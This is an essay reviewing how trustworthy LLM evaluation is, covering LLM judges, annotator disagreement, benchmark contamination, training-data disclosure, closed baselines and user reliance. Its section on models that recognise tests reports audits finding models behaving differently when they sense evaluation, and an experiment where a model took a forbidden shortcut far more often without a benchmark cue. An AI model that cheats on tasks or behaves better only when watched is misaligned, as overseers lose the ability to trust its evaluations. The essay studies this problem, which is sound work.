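They tested 18 LLMs as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, or 35.3 per cent. This rose to 47.3 per cent when each judge used its best prompt, a rather generous measure because the best prompt was chosen after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while many of the failures came from small open models. Results also depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on one dataset and none passing on a dataset about loneliness where the humans agreed at 0.90.

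Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, are more optimistic. They and 13 LLMs classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most with each other, their average agreement was 0.61, and every LLM except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The human standard was not very high, since the researchers coded without practice or discussion. Still, the study is good evidence that current LLMs can apply written rules about as consistently as attentive people who are new to a task.

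On those seven tasks, an LLM matched a given human 89 per cent of the time when the other two humans agreed with each other, but only 66 per cent when they did not. Because LLMs differed from people more often on texts that people also disagreed about, it is harder to treat the human label as simply correct and the LLM's as a mistake.

### How disagreement entered the framework

Plank was already working on this problem in 2022, when she introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement among annotators, as distinct from error. "Establishing Trustworthiness" hardly discusses it. She brought label variation and trust together in stages, beginning with her keynote at the main NLP conference in August 2024. In the abstract, published in ACL's *Keynotes* (2024), she proposes variation in models' inputs, in their outputs and in research itself as a remedy for lost trust.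 In the Maryland talk two months later, label variation still had its own part, after the four desiderata.

In *Human-centered LLMs for Inclusive Language Technology* (2025), Plank argues that uncertainty arises because language varies between dialects and speakers, and because people interpret the same text differently. Current models handle this uncertainty badly, often giving one confident answer where several are plausible. She then returns to Hays's sentence about trust and to the thought experiment in which each request goes to the right model. On her account, trustworthy models should signal when they may be wrong or when a request has several reasonable readings.

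Variation in language fits the 2023 framework easily, because a score on standard German is weak evidence about Bavarian. Variation in labels is a more fundamental problem. If 60 of 100 parents think a nervous child would enjoy a film and 40 do not, a benchmark that records only "yes" gives full marks to a model that is certain of it. The score is then a poor description of what the model can do, since the best answer would mention the split. Variety in research is less closely connected to trust. Interdisciplinary teams may well build better systems, but a user learns nothing about a model's origin or capacity from knowing that its makers came from several disciplines.

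### Keeping the disagreement

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025, revised 2026) take the argument further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, citing the 2023 paper for the shift from separate tasks to open-ended ones. They write that researchers once treated disagreement as noise, and later as a signal that could improve models. They argue that it should now be a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values.

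Xu et al. are mainly concerned with preference datasets, in which people judge which of a model's answers are better so that developers can train on the results. Major public datasets contain one person's judgement per item or merge several into one. Xu et al. report a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. In one case where neither annotator was wrong, the request was for blue cocktail recipes, and one preferred a response that went straight to the recipes while the other preferred one with a chatty introduction.

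Other cases are less clear. Xu and colleagues describe 100 people who judged whether "Advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence saying that technological advances generally do. Eighty-two said it did, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The 17 have a point, because what is generally true of technology may not be true of electronics. The last person may have misclicked or had an unusual reading in mind, and we can't tell which from the count.

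This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to preserve variation and remove error, and Xu et al. admit that separating the two reliably remains hard. They point to work by Weber-Genzel, Plank and others in which annotators' own explanations help to interpret a disagreement without fully resolving it. They also recommend publishing each annotator's judgements, which is sensible whether or not the problem is solved, because researchers can merge individual labels later but cannot recover them from an average.

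The claim that disagreement is valuable in itself is less convincing. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set of instructions, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Much of the earlier disagreement had been about what the instructions meant, and removing it seems to have done no harm. Disagreement about values is worth keeping because the people who hold those values matter, but that reason does not apply to every disagreement among annotators.

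Label variation also complicates the case for LLM judges, because a judge can match the majority label without reflecting how other people labelled the text. Omar and colleagues found four LLMs that passed their test on a set of conversations rated for safety. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed, all in the Latinx group. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 40 answers per text from each of four LLMs and compared the spread with that of human labels. The two were only weakly correlated, at 0.20 to 0.24. The models were small or inexpensive, and the human spread is a rough estimate because only three to five people labelled each Reddit comment in the study.

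### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Litschko and colleagues worried that the test might contain the wrong tasks, or tasks that the model had already seen. They did not consider a model that behaves differently because it recognizes the test.

This is now a practical problem. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested than it had found in the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, it found signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives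 little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told that it is being tested. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task on which they could cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt included an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, did so in 57 and 53 per cent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. But if the result holds up, a model could behave much better on a recognizable test than in use. Expert-written diagnostic examples in a standard format may be especially easy to recognize,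 so the 2023 proposal is more exposed to this problem than a test built from ordinary users' requests.

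## Data origin, closed models and the trust of users

A model may also do well on a test because its training data contained the questions. Litschko and colleagues discuss this problem, test data leakage, under D4, knowledge of data origin. Developers rarely describe their web-scale training data in full, so outsiders usually can't tell whether it contains an established test. They also can't tell how much it contains about films and frightened children, which would help them judge the model's answer to the parent.

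Test data can leak into a model's training data without anyone being dishonest. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways this happens. Developers collect web pages on which someone has posted the test, the test's creators build it from public material such as Wikipedia, or a company stores the questions that testers type into its model and trains the next model on them.

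Litschko and colleagues also worry about LLM-generated text. Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that crowd workers, whom researchers pay to write or label examples, were widely using LLMs to do it. A dataset meant to record human judgements, including human label variation, then partly contains model output. Training on such text can also make later models overestimate common events and underestimate rare ones, an effect that Shumailov and colleagues named the "curse of recursion".

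For example, suppose one film review in a thousand uses a certain kind of understatement. A model that reproduces this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 reviews has a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of never using it. If that happens, a second model trained only on those reviews will have no examples of it. Developers can prevent this by keeping the original reviews in the training data, but to do that they have to know which reviews people wrote.

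### Testing on something different

The paper's third proposal is to always use cross-X evaluation and state what X is. X was traditionally a property of the data, such as its source, date, author, language or domain. Litschko and colleagues extend it to tasks and capabilities, because a claim that an LLM can do something new is also a claim about how it performs beyond what it learned from.

Suppose a developer trains a small classifier only on film reviews, then tests it on reviews of kitchen appliances. Here X is the domain. The names of admired directors no longer help, and "unpredictable" no longer signals praise as it does for a plot. If the classifier still gets 82 per cent right, it has probably learned something general about how people express approval.

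An LLM that gets 82 per cent is harder to interpret. Suppose a share c of the test reviews were in its training data with their star ratings, and it remembers all of those. If g is its accuracy on the other reviews, then

score = c + (1 − c)g

With no leakage (c = 0), g is 0.82. If c is 0.4, g falls to 0.70, and if c is 0.64, g is 0.50, which is chance level. Someone who doesn't know c can't tell these cases apart. Even c = 0 would not establish the claim, because the model may have read many other appliance reviews, in which case the domain was not new to it.

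A shop that sells kettles may only want to know how well the model handles ordinary kettle reviews, and the best test of that is a fresh sample of them, whether or not the domain is new. So it is too strong to say that cross-X evaluation is always necessary, though it is necessary when someone claims that an ability transfers. It is also harder to apply to capabilities than to domains, since two tasks with different names may need much the same skill.

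Time is the easiest X for outsiders to control, because a question written after a model's training cut-off can't have leaked into its training data. Zhang and colleagues recall that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten Codeforces programming problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. But each new model has a later cut-off, so testers have to keep writing new questions, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

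### How much leaks

Leakage affects prominent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely used to report progress. It consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, which a model has to fix by changing the code. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the problem's wording for some problems. This test did not measure how much leakage raised any model's score.

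Researchers can measure much more when the training data are public, as they are for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5 per cent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed this. Spiesberger and colleagues also searched for "semantic duplicates", problems that are essentially the same but worded differently. They found at least one for 76 per cent of the problems in a CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates.

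They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it hadn't trained on. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of the rate in real training data, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. So holding back part of a benchmark is a poor form of cross-X evaluation, and a new test should come from a different source.

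Some semantic duplicates are harmless. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a task most programmers have seen many times. Someone who needs a list flattened loses nothing if the model's training data included that task. Duplicates matter when people take the benchmark score as evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

Public data also let users investigate single answers. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, highlights passages in an Olmo model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows the source documents. If the parent asked an Olmo model about the film, the tool might show that one sentence of the answer also appears on a review site. A match does not prove that the model relied on that document, and the tool would miss a paraphrase.

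### What developers disclose

Most developers don't make such checks possible. When Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models in September 2024, they found that four had public training data and five more had published how much their data overlapped with tests. They want every developer who reports a score on a public test to publish either the training data or the overlap, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. Publishing the overlap is a sensible compromise for companies that want to keep their data secret. But outsiders would have to trust the figures, and the usual methods of measuring overlap would miss most reworded test questions.

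Voluntary disclosure seems to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. The 2025 edition added new criteria and companies, which may explain part of the fall. But there were also clear lapses. For example, Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

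According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*, EU law has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce this since August 2026. Providers can say less about data they licensed. According to Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, providers use the official template to give the amount of data in broad bands, the date when collection ended, and a yes or no for each type of source.

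On the day enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, giving mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries. Even a complete summary would not resolve the kettle example, because a "yes" for web data doesn't show whether the data included appliance reviews. The cut-off date is more useful, because testers can write questions about events after it.

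### Are closed models bad baselines?

A baseline is an existing model that researchers compare a new one against. Litschko and colleagues write that closed models such as GPT-4, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, make untrustworthy baselines because they change over time and their training data are unknown. They cite Rogers (2023), who proposed in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* that reviewers should not be able to demand a comparison with any model that is not "open and reasonably reproducible".

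Suppose a student's new method scores 85 on negated reviews and a closed model scores 88. The closed model may use a better method, or the same method with more data, or its training data may have included the test. The student can't find out which, and so learns little about the new method. The closed model's score may also change over time. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of recognizing prime numbers on which results differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that study, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of that model.

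A developer can solve one of these problems without the other. If it releases only the model's parameters, people can keep a fixed version for as long as they like, but they still won't know whether the test was in the training data. Many "open" models are therefore less trustworthy as baselines than the word suggests.

The argument for including closed models is that the strongest models are often closed, so leaving them out misstates what is possible. If researchers test only weaker open models and conclude that LLMs can't handle understatement, they may already be wrong when their paper is published. Litschko and colleagues themselves cite Samuel Bowman's warning that underclaiming what models can do also obscures our knowledge of them, and a ban on closed models would encourage such underclaiming.

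However, they do not propose a ban, writing only that closed models should not be an "isolated measure of progress", which leaves room for reporting them alongside others. Rogers likewise accepts a closed model's result as evidence that some combination of current methods and data can reach that level. Michaelov and colleagues agree, and add that closed models are fine for producing solutions that people can verify, such as mathematical proofs, since a proof's correctness does not depend on its source.

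The models a paper should test depend on its claim. If it claims that no current model can do something, it has to test the strongest ones and report the version and date of each. If it claims that a training method helps, the best comparison is the same open model with and without that method, and GPT-4's score is irrelevant. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system for major NLP conferences, similarly tells reviewers to request closed models only when the comparison bears directly on the paper's claim.

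### Whether people rely on the answers

Better evidence about a model doesn't ensure that people will use it well. Litschko and colleagues distinguish a model's trustworthiness from users' trust in it, and ask whether people may already trust ChatGPT too much. They want researchers to study what users do with a model's output over many interactions, including whether they verify, revise or simply accept it.

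Litschko and colleagues cite two studies of explanations. González and colleagues (2021) gave people spoken or written explanations for a system's answers to questions and recorded whether they accepted the answers. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) discuss how explanations can promote over-reliance or undermine trust. A fluent explanation could persuade the parent to accept bad advice about the film, and a clumsy one could lead them to reject good advice. This complicates the paper's request that LLMs explain which knowledge and skills they used, because even accurate explanations might leave users worse at spotting mistakes.

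In describing the first study, Litschko and colleagues treat accepting an answer as trusting it. A recent experiment suggests that people can do one without the other. For *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two LLM-written drafts, each about 300 words long, on scientific papers about Mars exploration. Participants could ask an LLM questions as they worked. For one draft, the interface linked the LLM's answers to passages in the papers, as many commercial tools do. For the other, it split each answer into separate claims, marked those that the papers did not support, and showed what the answer had left out.

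On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the LLM was 4.22 with ordinary links and 3.68 with the detailed interface, a statistically significant difference. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (length of the longer version)

Participants trusted the LLM less with the detailed interface but kept about as much of its text. Reliance, which ignores common words such as "the", was 0.75 with the detailed interface and 0.73 with ordinary links. Participants also found the detailed interface harder to use, and may not have had time to act on their doubts.

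The measure has a serious weakness, though. Someone who checks a draft of 150 content words and corrects its one false figure gets a reliance score of 0.993, almost the same as someone who never read it. The study therefore can't show whether the warnings helped people correct errors. It was also small, and the team excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, mostly for reasons such as rushing or technical delays. Still, it is good evidence that trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

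### Publishing what the model has said before

Such studies are slow and expensive, so Litschko and colleagues suggest publishing a model's history of inputs and outputs as a fallback. The parent could then look up what the model told other parents about frightening films, without access to the model's internals. The researchers compare this to Karl Popper's principle that scientific hypotheses must be falsifiable, and write that a single incorrect prediction on a similar task "can already tell us plenty" about a model's trustworthiness.

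Popper's principle fits universal claims best. A single misread negation refutes the claim that a model never misreads negations. Users who can tolerate some errors need to know how often the model makes them. How much they can learn about that rate from a single error depends on how someone found it.

Suppose a model is wrong on either 1 per cent or 20 per cent of similar requests, and the parent considers both equally likely. If the parent picks one past answer at random and it is wrong, the probability that the error rate is 20 per cent rises from 50 to 95 per cent (0.20/0.21). If the parent searches through 10,000 answers until they find an error, that probability barely changes, because a model with either error rate would almost certainly have made one. People who look for mistakes usually search this way. A random sample is much more useful, and it can also justify trust. If 300 randomly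 chosen answers contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent.

A single error can matter more when it is very serious, such as a lethal dose in medical advice, or when it exposes a fault likely to recur. But someone first has to confirm that it is an error. For example, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

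Privacy is a bigger obstacle to publishing conversations. People tell LLMs about their illnesses, debts and children, and removing names may not be enough to hide who they are. In *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) asked 379 users how much various standards matter for LLMs. Privacy received the highest average rating, 87.3 out of 100, compared with 75.8 for performance. A conversation history would be most valuable in medicine and law, but publishing one would also do the most harm there. A company could publish only the conversations of people who agree, but these people may ask different things from those who refuse.

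The company would also have a strong incentive to leave out embarrassing answers, so an outsider should choose the sample. The history would soon become less relevant, since past outputs are a guide to future ones only if the model stays the same. Publication would also leak more test data, because developers could train their next model on the published questions. Rogers warns that they may patch the specific failures researchers report without fixing the underlying problem. Researchers would then need new questions to find out whether the model had improved.

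A limited version of the proposal already exists. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, publishes the individual prompts and each model's responses alongside the scores, so anyone can recount the errors or look for patterns in them. It avoids most of the privacy problem because the prompts are test questions rather than private conversations. The parent can use it to see how a model handles film reviews, but probably won't find a question about a nervous ten-year-old.
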